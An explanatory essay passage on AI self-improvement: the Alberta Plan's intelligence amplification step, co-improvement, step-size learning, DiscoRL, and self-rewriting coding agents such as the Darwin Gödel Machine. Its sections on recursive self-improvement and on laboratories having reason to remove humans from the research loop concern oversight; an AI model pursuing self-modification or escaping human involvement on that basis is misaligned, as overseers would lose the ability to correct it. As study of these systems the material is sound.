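For step 12, the researchers want to demonstrate an agent that increases the speed and overall decision-making capacity of a second agent "in non-trivial ways". They describe two versions.

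The Alberta Plan calls the simpler version an exo-cerebellum. The cerebellum is a part of the brain that helps coordinate fine movements, partly through prediction. An external one would give its partner predictions and useful features, and leave the decisions to the partner. In the greenhouse, it might warn the grower that the air will be dangerously damp in an hour.

The more ambitious version is an exo-cortex, which would also form policies (rules for choosing actions) and make plans. It might work out a week's heating schedule and show the grower where it improves on the current one. Sutton and colleagues expect an exo-cortex to "multiplicatively enhance the intelligence" of its partner. Taken literally, that means more able partners gain more. If an exo-cortex multiplied ability by one and a half, a partner who scores 10 would gain 5 points and one who scores 20 would gain 10. Sutton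 and colleagues want to study both versions with human and artificial partners.

The plan doesn't specify how to measure the gain or how large it has to be. A convincing demonstration would need scores for the partner alone, the amplifier alone, and the pair together. If the amplifier scores higher alone than the pair does, it is a replacement for the partner rather than an amplifier.

Intelligence amplification is the twelfth and last step mainly because it uses what the other steps produce. An exo-cerebellum needs to make predictions and construct features, and an exo-cortex also needs policies and planning. The researchers consider amplification an important part of reaching AI's full potential, but they call the last steps "less concrete" than the others and expect them to change a lot. They also want research on amplification to run alongside the earlier steps, following a separate sequence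 that they had not yet written.

### The Frost Hollow experiments

An amplifier built on prediction already existed when the plan came out. Pilarski, Butcher and colleagues (2022), in *The Frost Hollow Experiments*, placed a player in a winter clearing with a sunbeam in the middle and shelter at the edges. The player collects heat by standing in the sunbeam, and each full load of heat earns a point. Every so often a cold wind blows, and a player caught in the open loses the current load. Shelter is several steps away, so the player has to set off before the wind starts.

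For artificial players, the clearing is a row of seven positions, with the sunbeam in the middle and shelter at each end. A full load takes twelve steps in the sun. In the version where the wind comes at regular intervals, the calm between gusts is shorter than this, so the player has to protect a partial load through at least one gust.

A second agent, the co-agent, observes only whether the wind is blowing. It learns to predict the next gust, and when its prediction passes a fixed threshold, it sends the player a one-bit signal. Pilarski and colleagues call this Pavlovian signalling, after Pavlov's dogs, which learned to predict food but salivated automatically in response to the prediction. The signal has no built-in meaning for the player, which has to learn from its rewards to run for shelter when it receives one.

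On its own, the player never scored. With most kinds of co-agent, it learned to score regularly, whether the gusts came at fixed, random or slowly drifting intervals. The improvement depended heavily on the quality of the co-agent's predictions. With one co-agent that could barely represent time, the player scored about 30 of a possible 50 points per episode when the gusts came at regular intervals, but almost none when the intervals varied.

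The researchers had built the player without a clock or any memory of earlier gusts, so it could not anticipate the wind without the co-agent's signal. Its large improvement, from no points to dozens, is therefore weak evidence of how much the signal would help a player that could already keep time.

Even perfect information sometimes lowered the player's score. When Pilarski and colleagues cut a full load to eight steps, the player could finish one between two regular gusts, and it did well by staying in the sunbeam and ignoring the wind. A player with no co-agent learned to do this, but one that received perfect warnings scored lower, probably because it first had to learn that the warnings didn't matter.

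The researchers also built the clearing in virtual reality for a human player. COVID-19 restrictions kept them from recruiting volunteers, so the only participant was a member of the team. He played 90 five-minute rounds, some alone and some with one of two co-agents, which warned him by vibrating a hand-held controller. He scored slightly higher with a co-agent when the gusts were regular, but the difference was not statistically significant, and there was no clear difference when the gusts were random. The wind caught him less often with either co-agent when the gusts were regular, and with one of them when the gusts were random. With that co-agent and random gusts, he also spent less time in the sunbeam, which may be why his score didn't rise.

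The co-agent that could predict the wind more precisely was less useful to him. When the gusts were regular, its warnings didn't reliably come early enough until the sixth or seventh gust, while the cruder co-agent's warnings did after two. He trusted a co-agent sooner when it learned quickly, and sometimes too soon. He wrote, "I think I am too eager to off load the timing", because he had stopped counting sooner than he should have. An amplifier can evidently reduce its partner's effort, and a fair measurement of the gain has to subtract that loss.

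In both versions help went in one direction only. The co-agents learned from the wind, and nothing the player did could make them better.

### Is step 12 a singularity?

Sutton and colleagues don't use the terms "singularity" or "intelligence explosion" in the plan. Whether step 12 could lead to either depends on what the partner does with its extra ability.

Suppose an amplifier makes its partner 50 percent more capable. A tomato grower would grow better tomatoes, and the process would stop there. If an AI researcher uses the extra ability to improve the amplifier, the process is recursive, though it may still level off. If each round adds half as much as the one before, the researcher's ability goes from 1 to 1.5, then 1.75, then 1.875, and never reaches 2. If each round instead increases ability by 50 percent, it goes to 1.5, then 2.25, and passes 10 in the sixth round. How explosive that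 growth is depends on whether a round takes a week or ten years.

Step 12 requires only the initial gain. The plan comes closest to describing a loop when it mentions that an exo-cortex might amplify "part of a single agent". The amplifier and the part it amplifies would then belong to the same system, and an improvement in either could help the other. Pilarski and colleagues also say that their player and co-agent could be two parts of one decision-making system, but they didn't build a system in which the gains compound.

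If "singularity" means only the start of AI self-improvement, it comes at step 1 of the Alberta Plan rather than step 12, because the agent in step 1 already adjusts its own step sizes.

### Co-improvement

The "co-improvement" that Weston and Foerster proposed in 2025 adds a feedback loop that step 12 lacks, because people and AI systems would make each other better at AI research. Together they would choose problems, design benchmarks and experiments, run them, analyze the errors and work on safety.

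Weston and Foerster prefer this to self-improvement partly because they expect it to be faster. They don't think AI is mature enough to improve itself alone, and people and AI systems are currently good at different things. They point out that it took researchers a lot of work and many dead ends to find past advances such as the pairing of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures, with AlexNet, a neural network that learned from it. Better research tools should bring the next such advance sooner. They think AI already helps with research, but mostly as a by-product of its general ability. AI got better at coding once developers concentrated on it, and Weston and Foerster expect it to get better at research collaboration too if developers build benchmarks and training data for that.

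Their other reason is safety. An autonomous system might pursue a badly specified goal, but people who take part in every step have a chance to notice the mistake and change direction. People and AI could also work together on safety itself, and Weston and Foerster suggest that AI with superhuman skill in machine learning theory might help make AI provably safe.

Weston and Foerster offer no experiment comparing the two approaches, and their argument about speed holds only while people still contribute something the AI can't. As AI gets faster at its share of the work, the human share, such as Licklider's 15 percent, takes up more of the total time, and a company in a hurry has more reason to remove it. At that point, the faster route is no longer the safer one. Weston and Foerster expect AI to overtake people in more and more respects, and successful co-improvement to end in a superintelligence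 that can improve itself. They want people to remain part of every kind of decision even then, but their argument about speed gives a laboratory no reason to keep them.

The two proposals also disagree about when people should be involved. Sutton and colleagues give low priority to methods that rely on human help, because such methods usually don't improve as computing power grows. Weston and Foerster criticize plans for agents that learn from their own experience with little human cooperation, and this criticism applies to most of the Alberta Plan's first eleven steps.

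### Where the plan stands in 2026

Sutton now pursues the plan at his own company, Oak Lab, in Toronto. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reported that he and his former student Khurram Javed left Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company, to start the lab. It aims to build agents that learn from experience in real time. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, Sutton considers today's deep learning methods "weak and inefficient".

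The lab shares its name with step 11, but much of its immediate work belongs to step 2. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 interview, Sutton called that step "almost the most important" because it makes the others possible. Step 2 is about deep neural networks that keep learning, which is hard because a network that learns from one new example at a time tends to forget what it knew before. Oak can't work without a solution, since all of its components learn continually, as Sutton explained in the abstract of a 2025 NeurIPS talk, *The Oak Architecture*.

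Sutton and Javed hope to have much better methods for step 2 within a couple of years. They also want to run a trillion-parameter mind on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. Javed concedes that this is impossible with current technology but thinks it could be done in five to ten years. Sutton reasons that computers become about a hundred times more efficient in a decade, so the goal is plausible if 2,000 watts would be enough today. Javed believes the right algorithm could already do better than that, but neither described a system that does. The timetable calls for some caution, because Sutton mentioned during the interview that he had talked about investing that day with his hosts at Sequoia Capital, an investment firm.

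The plan's original period of five to ten years ends between 2027 and 2032. Four years in, its lead author is still looking for a satisfactory solution to step 2. Neither he nor Javed mentioned intelligence amplification in the interview.

Other companies' systems already do part of what step 12 describes. When Claude found out why Anthropic's training jobs were crashing, it sped up a second agent, the engineer, in a non-trivial way. But Claude is not the kind of agent the plan describes, because its weights don't change while it works. Sutton thinks a good assistant has to keep getting better at knowing what its user wants. To do that by changing its weights, it would have to learn from one person's corrections without forgetting everything else, which is the problem Oak Lab is trying to solve.

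## How can an agent improve its own learning?

An agent that learns from a single correction has to decide how much to change each of its weights. Changing them too little makes the correction useless, while changing them too much makes the agent lose what it knew before. Engineers usually set this in advance by choosing one step size for the whole network, but an agent can also learn its step sizes from experience. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind had a computer discover an entire learning rule.

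### A separate step size for each weight

Suppose the greenhouse agent predicts how many degrees warmer the air is indoors than outdoors. It multiplies each input x, such as a sensor reading, by a weight w and adds up the results. A thermometer then gives the true difference, and the error δ is that number minus the prediction. The ordinary rule changes each weight by the step size α times the error times the input:

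w ← w + α δ x

If the sun input is 1, the error is 4 degrees, and the step size is 0.1, then the weight on that input rises by 0.4. An input of zero contributes nothing to the prediction, so its weight stays the same.

No single step size suits every weight. If the agent has one input, fixed at 1, a step size of 1 corrects the whole error after one reading, including any part that came from a faulty reading. With a step size of 0.01, the agent hardly reacts to a faulty reading, but after the grower fits new glass, the agent needs 69 readings to correct half of the resulting error.

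Sutton (1992), in *Adapting Bias by Gradient Descent*, introduced an algorithm that learns a separate step size for each weight while the agent learns the weights themselves. Its name is Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta, or IDBD. For every input, the agent stores a weight w, the logarithm β of its step size, and a trace h. It updates them after each example, in this order:

| Update | What it does |
|---|---|
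| β ← β + θ δ x h | Raises or lowers the logarithm of the step size |
| α = e^β | Turns the logarithm into a step size |
| w ← w + α δ x | Applies the ordinary rule with this weight's own step size |
| h ← h [1 − α x²]⁺ + α δ x | Updates a fading record of the weight's recent changes |

The small plus sign means that a negative value in the brackets counts as zero.

The product δxh determines how the step size changes. Here δx gives the direction in which the latest error pushes the weight, and h gives the direction in which recent errors pushed it. The step size grows if the two agree, because the earlier steps were too short, and shrinks if they disagree, because the weight overshot. The meta step size θ sets how much each comparison changes the step size.

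An agent can adjust its own step sizes by gradient descent, which changes a number in whichever direction reduces the error. *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (2024) derives the update from the slope of the squared error with respect to β, the logarithm of the step size. Using the logarithm keeps every step size positive, and equal changes in β multiply the step size by equal factors, as *Learning Feature Relevance Through Step Size Adaptation in Temporal-Difference Learning* (2019) explains.

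The greenhouse agent now has one relevant input and one irrelevant one. The sun shines throughout, so its input is always 1, and it keeps the air 4 degrees warmer indoors. A blinking lamp on the water pump gives an input of +1 when lit and −1 when dark, and doesn't affect the temperature. Both weights start at 0 and both step sizes at 0.1, and θ is 0.05. The table gives the weights after each update.

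| Reading | Lamp | Error | Sun's step size | Lamp's step size | Sun's weight | Lamp's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 4.00 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | −1 | 4.00 | 0.108 | 0.092 | 0.83 | 0.03 |
| 3 | +1 | 3.14 | 0.123 | 0.092 | 1.22 | 0.32 |
| 4 | −1 | 3.10 | 0.145 | 0.088 | 1.67 | 0.05 |

At the first reading, the agent can't tell which input explains the warmth, so it credits both equally. At the second, the lamp is dark, the two contributions cancel, and the agent again predicts zero. Both errors push the sun's weight up, so δxh is 4 × 1 × 0.4, or 1.6. Multiplying by θ gives 0.08, which raises the sun's step size by about 8 percent. The first error raised the lamp's weight and the second lowers it, so the lamp's step size falls by about 8 percent. After four readings, the sun's step size is 64 percent larger than the lamp's.

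Even a relevant input's step size falls once its weight is nearly correct. When the sun's weight is close to 4, the remaining errors are mostly noise and push it alternately up and down, which shrinks the step size. *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* describes a test in which some of the correct weights stay constant and others keep flipping. IDBD learned small step sizes for the constant weights and kept large ones for those that flipped. The step size therefore reflects how much a weight still needs to change, which is more useful than relevance alone.

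Adam, a widely used training method, also adjusts the effective step for each weight, but it scales each update according to the recent size of that weight's gradients. It doesn't check whether a longer step would have reduced the error.

On certain drifting tasks, Sutton found that IDBD beat the ordinary rule and reached the best possible step sizes. A person still had to choose the starting step sizes and, more importantly, θ. Choosing θ may matter less than choosing a step size directly. *TIDBD* (2018) adapts the algorithm to agents that learn predictions partly from their own later predictions, and reports that results depended far less on θ than ordinary learning depended on its step size. An engineer could have the agent learn θ too, but would then need another number to set how fast θ changes. *Learning to Forget* (2026) extends the approach to weight decay, the rate at which a weight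 shrinks toward zero, and its version of IDBD still has a fixed meta step size. People also fix the objective, which is to make the squared error small.

### Why networks stop learning, and how continual backprop helps

IDBD was designed for an agent with a fixed set of inputs. A deep neural network also creates new inputs for itself, because each hidden unit combines signals from the layer before it and passes the result on. Backpropagation, the standard training method, calculates how each weight contributed to the error and adjusts the weight accordingly. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) showed that networks trained this way gradually lose the ability to learn new things. This differs from forgetting, in which a network gets worse at old tasks.

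Their main test was a long series of small tasks made from the labeled pictures in ImageNet. In each task, the network was trained on 1,200 pictures to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, and then tested on 200 others. The tasks didn't get harder, so falling scores would mean that the network was learning less well. It got up to 88 percent right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th it did about as well as a network with no hidden layers, or worse, at every step size the researchers tried.

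The cause seems to be a loss of variety. A new network starts with small random weights, so its units respond to different things. During long training, many units stop activating, others become duplicates, and the weights grow large. Backpropagation doesn't add new randomness. Surprisingly, Adam and other popular techniques made the problem worse.

Continual backprop is ordinary backpropagation with a slow replacement of units. The network keeps a running score u of how much each hidden unit contributes:

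u ← 0.99 u + 0.01 × (size of the unit's output) × (total size of its outgoing weights)

If a unit's output is 2 and its outgoing weights are 0.5 and −0.3, its current contribution is 2 × (0.5 + 0.3), or 1.6. A unit that outputs zero contributes nothing, so its score falls by one percent at each update. Every so often, the algorithm gives the unit with the lowest score new random incoming weights. It sets the outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit can't disturb what the network already does. Since this also gives the unit a score of zero, the algorithm protects it from replacement for a set number of updates. In one experiment, the algorithm replaced one of the 512 units in the last hidden layer about once every 200 updates.

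With this change, the network kept its ability to learn through 5,000 ImageNet tasks. Some existing remedies, including a penalty on large weights, also worked fairly well, but not as well as this one. In a second experiment, Dohare and colleagues gave a network five kinds of picture to recognize, then ten, and so on up to 100, and compared it with networks trained from scratch on the same pictures. The network trained with standard backprop was more accurate at first, lost this advantage after 40 kinds, and ended 5 percent less accurate than the fresh network. With continual backprop, this deficit disappeared.

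The most dramatic failure involved a simulated ant learning to walk. The ant improved for about 3 million steps and then got worse, although nothing in its world had changed. After 20 million steps it failed every attempt. With continual backprop and a slight penalty on large weights, the ant kept improving for the full 50 million steps.

Continual backprop mostly preserves an ability the network had at the start. Dohare and colleagues fixed the formula for the score, the rate of replacement and the length of the protected period, and they chose the settings for the ImageNet tasks by trying combinations and keeping the best. The network never adjusts any of these from its own experience.

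Replacing units also doesn't cure forgetting. In the experiment with 100 kinds of picture, the network kept training on the old kinds as it learned the new ones. In his interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton proposed combining the two methods. Most weights would have tiny step sizes, which would protect old knowledge from each new example, and replacing units would keep adding new features. His cofounder Khurram Javed thinks engineers would have to train a new language model from scratch, rather than switch these algorithms on in an existing one, so that the model learned how to learn along with everything else.

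### How Oak tests and replaces its own abstractions

Oak, the agent design that Sutton's company is named after, would learn a separate step size for every weight. In the abstract of a talk on Oak, which the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute posted in 2025, Sutton wrote that it would do this by "online cross-validation". The agent first uses each new example to test whether learning from earlier examples has helped, and then learns from the new one.

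The name stands for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of acting together with a rule for when to stop. When the greenhouse agent makes dry air a subtask, it learns an option for drying the air and a model of the result. The model might predict that after an hour the air will be dry and the heating bill higher. The agent can then treat drying the air as a single step in a plan, without working out each vent adjustment.

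What the agent learns depends heavily on how it defines the subtask. Suppose that opening the vents wide on a freezing night dries the air in ten minutes but damages seedlings, which lowers the reward by 15 points. Running the heater with one vent ajar takes an hour and lowers the reward by 4. An agent whose only goal was dry air would open the vents. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) instead keeps the original reward and adds a bonus for the feature when the option ends. With a bonus of 10, opening the vents scores −5 and running the heater scores 6, so the agent learns to use the heater. In the paper's experiments, options learned this way were much more likely to be useful in planning than those from several earlier methods.

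Oak would learn its features, options and models together and record how useful each one is. If its plans never use the dry-air option, it can drop the subtask and try another feature. If they often use it, Oak can combine dry air with other features to make new ones, such as "dry now, with rain on the way", which can lead to their own subtasks. The agent could therefore keep building new abstractions from earlier ones for as long as it has the computing power to maintain them.

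The reward and the procedure for creating and judging abstractions would stay the same. Sutton hopes that the core of the design will fit in about five pages of code, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). Nobody knows yet whether the design works at scale. Oak depends on reliable continual learning, and Sutton told the audience at MIT that "we don't have it yet". This was his main reason for having no large examples to show.

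### A learning rule that a computer discovered

IDBD and continual backprop adjust parts of a learning rule that people wrote. Researchers at Google DeepMind (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) searched for the rule itself and published the result, DiscoRL, in Nature. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes equations that determine how an agent changes after it acts and receives rewards. In DiscoRL, a second neural network, called the meta-network, replaces those equations. It takes in the agent's actions, rewards and predictions and produces targets, and the agent adjusts its predictions and its choice of actions toward them.

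The search adjusted the weights of the meta-network, which started out random, so the rule was useless at first. A large population of agents, each in its own game, learned by this rule. The system then measured how well they played and traced the result back through their updates to calculate how each weight in the meta-network should change to make such agents perform better. Repeating this gradually produced a strong rule.

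Some of the agents' predictions had no assigned meaning, so the search could determine how they were used. These predictions came to carry information about large rewards ahead and about how varied the agent's future actions would be. People still chose the games, the kinds of output an agent has, and the goal of earning more reward. They also designed the method that adjusted the meta-network, and that method did not change as the rule improved.

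Oh and colleagues discovered one version of the rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games and tested it on two collections of unfamiliar games. Adding those collections to the search then produced a stronger version, Disco103. On a range of difficult benchmarks, the discovered rules matched or beat the best human-designed rules. They also worked on games left out of the search and for agents much larger than those used in it. Oh, Hessel and colleagues had earlier found a rule in toy environments that carried over to Atari games but performed only modestly there (*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, 2020).

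The advantage over human designs doesn't hold everywhere. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) trained small agents on six standard tasks to compare Disco103 with DQN, a rule that people designed about a decade earlier. Disco103 won on two of the six, including the game Qbert, where it scored 874 to DQN's 409, but on a simulated moon landing it scored 94 to DQN's 188. The search that produced Disco103 used larger agents that learned from images, so this was a severe test of how well it transfers.

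Discovery also takes a lot of computation. According to Gaspard, the search for Disco103 occupied 2,048 specialized processor cores for 60 hours. In his own project, GREMLIN, he tried to do without games made by people. He used random neural networks to generate small games, kept sixteen in which learning improved play, and ran a search like DiscoRL's on them. The search used 225 million steps of play, compared with about 34 billion for Disco57. The resulting rule beat the random rule it started from on all 26 games he tried, ten of which were not used in the search, but it lost to DQN on all six of the standard tasks. In Space Invaders, three of its five agents came close to DQN's score and the other two did worse than agents trained with the random starting rule. Gaspard ran the search only once, so it isn't clear how often it would succeed.

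*From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) tested Disco103 in teams, where each agent's partner is also learning. In a cooperative cooking game, agents trained with Disco103 scored 9.96 on average with unfamiliar partners, while agents trained with a standard human-designed method scored 2.99. The paper also showed that a team's score can rise while one of its agents gets worse, if the partner learns to compensate. In short runs of a navigation task, the team's score rose by about 1.07, but it fell by 0.12 when the researchers paired the trained agent with the original, untrained version of its partner.

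Other researchers use language models to propose new rules as code. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) evolves candidate rules this way but keeps the agent's network design, optimizer and training loop fixed.

### Does better learning compound?

A better learning rule helps an agent learn about its world faster, but the gains compound only if the rule also speeds up the search for the next rule, which is a different problem. Disco103 specifies how a game-playing agent learns from rewards, but not how the DeepMind system should adjust a meta-network. Similarly, the greenhouse agent may learn excellent step sizes for the sun and the lamp without getting better at choosing θ.

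A better rule could also help the search indirectly. Better players reach parts of a game that weak players never see, which gives the system more to learn from. Faster learners could allow shorter trials, but DiscoRL replaced its agents after 20 to 200 million steps, and an engineer would have to shorten those lifetimes to save any time.

Suppose a search takes 60 hours and finds a rule that halves the time agents need to learn. If all of that time goes to training agents, the next search could take 30 hours and the one after that 15. If half of the 60 hours goes to work that the new rule doesn't speed up, the next searches take 45 hours, then 37.5, then 33.75, and no search takes less than 30. Both calculations assume that every search halves the learning time again.

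A second round of search may also find no improvement, or do harm. Luo and Li trained Disco103 further on cooperative tasks, then froze the revised rules and tested them on new agents. The revised rule lowered the later score by 0.36 when the partners had learned from experience they shared with the agent, and raised it by 0.21 when the partners had learned separately. These are small effects from one kind of task, but they don't suggest that a discovered rule is easy to improve by repeating the process.

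Another approach is to improve the search directly. *DiscoGen* (2026) includes a system that rewrites an AI agent's instructions while the agent looks for better learning algorithms. One set of improved instructions includes advice to start with the size of the network and to avoid gaining on one Atari game at the expense of another. Some of the instructions are sound general advice, but much of the text consists of target scores and network sizes for two particular games, which would be of little use in a search for anything else.

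Researchers know little about which search method works best. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the main ones and reports a "severe lack of comparison" in earlier work. An automated system that had to choose its own search method would have little evidence to go on.

An agent's knowledge can compound even if its learning rule never changes. A child who has learned to read can learn other things faster with the same brain. Oak is meant to work this way, with each useful abstraction making others easier to form. If it succeeds, an agent could become far more capable within one lifetime while its five pages of code stayed the same. To improve the code too, the agent would have to learn enough about AI research to rewrite it itself.

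## What has happened when AI agents were set to build better agents?

An agent could rewrite itself, with each version editing the code of the next, or many AI systems could divide up the research that produces the next model without changing themselves. Researchers have tried both since 2025. Older ideas behind these experiments explain why the researchers settled for testing changes, when the original plan was to prove that the changes would work.

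### Two routes to a loop

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) argued that dividing up the research is the more direct route to an intelligence explosion. AI research consists of loosely connected jobs, such as inventing training algorithms, building benchmarks and designing chips, and none of them needs a system that can do everything. Companies can automate these jobs one by one, and if they eventually automate them all, AI technology improves itself without any single system modifying its own code.

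A self-rewriting agent would need all the same skills, and they would have to work together inside one system. Drexler thought this would make it harder to build and saw no gain in performance. He thought automated research might produce such agents but didn't need them. He also pointed out that a central developer can pool experience. A maker of self-driving cars can learn from millions of miles of driving a day, then train one new version, test it and send it to every car, while a car that rewrote its own software could learn only from its own trips.

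Drexler's description fits AI companies in 2026, where agents write code for the next model while the agents' own weights stay fixed. But he expected separate, specialized systems to do most of the jobs, whereas today one general-purpose model does many of them. He was arguing about which route is easier, and although he saw "no obvious limits" to the pace of automated research, he didn't estimate how fast it would grow.

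An agent can learn to build agents only if something rewards it for doing so. In *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, Alexander asked whether any learning environment could provide that reward. He was replying to researchers who had argued that reward is enough to produce every ability we associate with intelligence. If they are right, there should be an environment that teaches an agent to design learning agents, since that is one of those abilities.

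Alexander described a candidate environment that picks a random number and requires the agent to write a new agent, the child, in exactly that many keystrokes. It then scores how good the child is and gives the parent that score as a reward. Fixing the length prevents the parent from gaining more reward by writing many trivial children. Suppose a trivial child scores 1 point and takes 10 keystrokes, while a better one scores 2 points and takes 100. A parent free to choose the length would get five times as much reward per keystroke from trivial children.

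Such experiments lack a good general measure of how capable an agent is. No computer can exactly calculate the best-known general measure of an agent's intelligence, and it isn't clear that the available approximations capture what people mean by a good agent. An experimenter can avoid the problem by choosing a narrow measure, such as the share of software bugs an agent can fix, but then the experiment only encourages improvement at that task. Alexander wrote that if agents built by other agents turned out better than the best ones people had designed, it might be "the beginning of the singularity", apparently meaning the start of AI self-improvement. He doubted that it would happen.

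### The Gödel machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change would raise its expected utility, the quantity it should maximize. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel. One part of the program works on its task while another searches for mathematical proofs, starting from a formal description of the program's code, surroundings and utility. According to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), the machine may even rewrite the proof searcher, so it isn't limited by a fixed improver as most other systems are.

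The Gödel machine is impractical because it must prove that a change will help before making it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that gains a new tool for running tests. Whether the tool helps depends on when a language model decides to use it and how the model interprets the results, and a tool that works well in one setup may confuse the agent in another. A proof would have to cover how billions of weights respond to the tool while the agent repairs bugs that nobody has reported yet. Zhang and colleagues consider such proofs impossible in practice without very restrictive assumptions, so a real Gödel machine might never change itself. In 2025 Weston and Foerster still classed full recursive self-improvement as a theoretical vision, with the Gödel machine as their example.

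### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues replaced proof with testing. Their Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple coding agent that can run commands and edit files. It keeps an archive of every working agent descended from the first, and repeats these steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favoring agents that score well and have few working children.
2. A separate language model reads the record of a task the parent failed and writes up one general improvement, in the form of a bug report.
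3. The parent makes that improvement to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 test tasks. If it passes this stage it attempts 50 more, and on the harder benchmark the strongest agents then attempt another 140.
5. The child joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The last step matters because a change that hurts at first may make a later one possible. For the same reason, the system doesn't always choose the agent with the best score. If *a* is an agent's score as a fraction and *n* its number of working children, its chance of selection is proportional to

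1 / (1 + e^(−10(a − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

A childless agent that scores 50 percent has a weight of 0.5, about ten times the weight of a childless agent that scores 20 percent. Once the stronger agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05 and the two are about equally likely to be picked.

Zhang and colleagues ran the loop for 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects. The best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 percent. The best human-designed open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organizers had checked scored 51 percent on the same tasks. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents' improvements included viewing files a few lines at a time, and trying several solutions and having a model choose the best. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost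 about $22,000.

All the improvement was in the harness, because the language models' weights stayed frozen. The rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive didn't change either. Some of the improvements also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wasn't used in the SWE-bench run, the original agent scored 19 percent and the agent evolved in that run scored 59.5 percent. The agent evolved on Polyglot improved much less with other models, beating the original by only about one percentage point with each of two models that weren't used in its run.

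The most informative experiments removed one part of the system at a time. The Polyglot scores here come from a sample of 50 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Only the latest working agent is kept | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| The best-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

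The third row tests whether improvements compound. In that version, better designs still accumulate, but the agent that edits them never improves. The version's gains tapered off quickly, and it ended 11 points behind the full system on SWE-bench. Only 32.5 percent of the new agents it produced could still edit code, compared with 51.3 percent in the full system. Both results suggest that agents that are better at fixing software are also better at modifying their own code.

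However, the full run cost more than twice as much as the run with the fixed editor, which cost about $10,000. The full system gained about 1.4 points per thousand dollars, and the fixed editor about 1.9. The version that kept only its latest agent rewrote itself at every step but gained just 3 points. One bad edit damaged everything that came after it, so a self-rewriting system evidently needs a way to return to earlier versions.

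Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have kept improving. They expect further progress to depend on better reasoning by the underlying models, which the loop can't change. They suggest that a future version could rewrite its own training code, but they didn't try this because training a large model costs so much.

### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that has been applied to the training of its own models, though it works on other programs, not on itself. A person provides a problem description, a first program and an evaluator, which is code that scores proposed solutions. The system shows earlier programs from a database to Google's Gemini models, which propose changes. A fast model supplies many ideas and a stronger one supplies better ones. The evaluator runs and scores each new program, and the best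 correct ones go into the database for the next round. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the system also deliberately keeps some variety among the stored programs, for example in length and complexity.

One of AlphaEvolve's programs schedules work in Google's data centers and recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources worldwide. Another simplified a circuit in an upcoming AI chip. A third splits up large matrix multiplications more efficiently. It sped up an important piece of the training code for Gemini, which AlphaEvolve itself runs on, by 23 percent and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent.

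Code that runs 23 percent faster takes about 19 percent less time. Since AlphaEvolve's speed-up cut total training time by only 1 percent, the code it improved must have accounted for only about a twentieth of that total. Even making this code infinitely fast would have saved only about 5 percent. Larger savings require improvements to many other parts of the process, each of which can save no more than its own share of the time.

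A training run of 100 days would now finish one day sooner. For the gain to compound, the next version of AlphaEvolve would have to find improvements faster as a result, and Google DeepMind didn't report whether it did. The saving in engineers' time may matter more, because optimizing such code used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments with AlphaEvolve. The announcement doesn't give the cost of the searches, or scores from successive rounds that would show whether the gains were slowing.

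People are also still needed to define success. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that mathematicians using AlphaEvolve worked for months to find the constraints and rewards that would lead it to valid solutions. The system can produce impressive results when it has a good evaluator. Google DeepMind tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, and it improved on the best known solution in about a fifth of them.

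### The Darwin machine's successors

Later systems have built on the Darwin Gödel Machine. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists scores for several of them and for the Self-Improving Coding Agent, which came out the same year as the Darwin Gödel Machine and improved from 17 to 53 percent on a sample of SWE-bench tasks. The scores can't be compared directly, because the systems use different language models and different samples. The systems differ in more interesting ways in how they search.

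The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agent to build on by the results of the agent's whole line of descendants rather than by the agent's own score, as *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains. Suppose agent A scores 50 percent and its two children score 45 and 48, while agent B scores 40 and its children score 55 and 60. The Darwin machine's formula favors A, while the Huxley machine favors B. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a theorem that a system which knew the true value of the Huxley machine's measure for every agent could, under reasonable assumptions, simulate Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The true value depends on descendants that don't exist yet, so a real system has to estimate it from the few it has tested.

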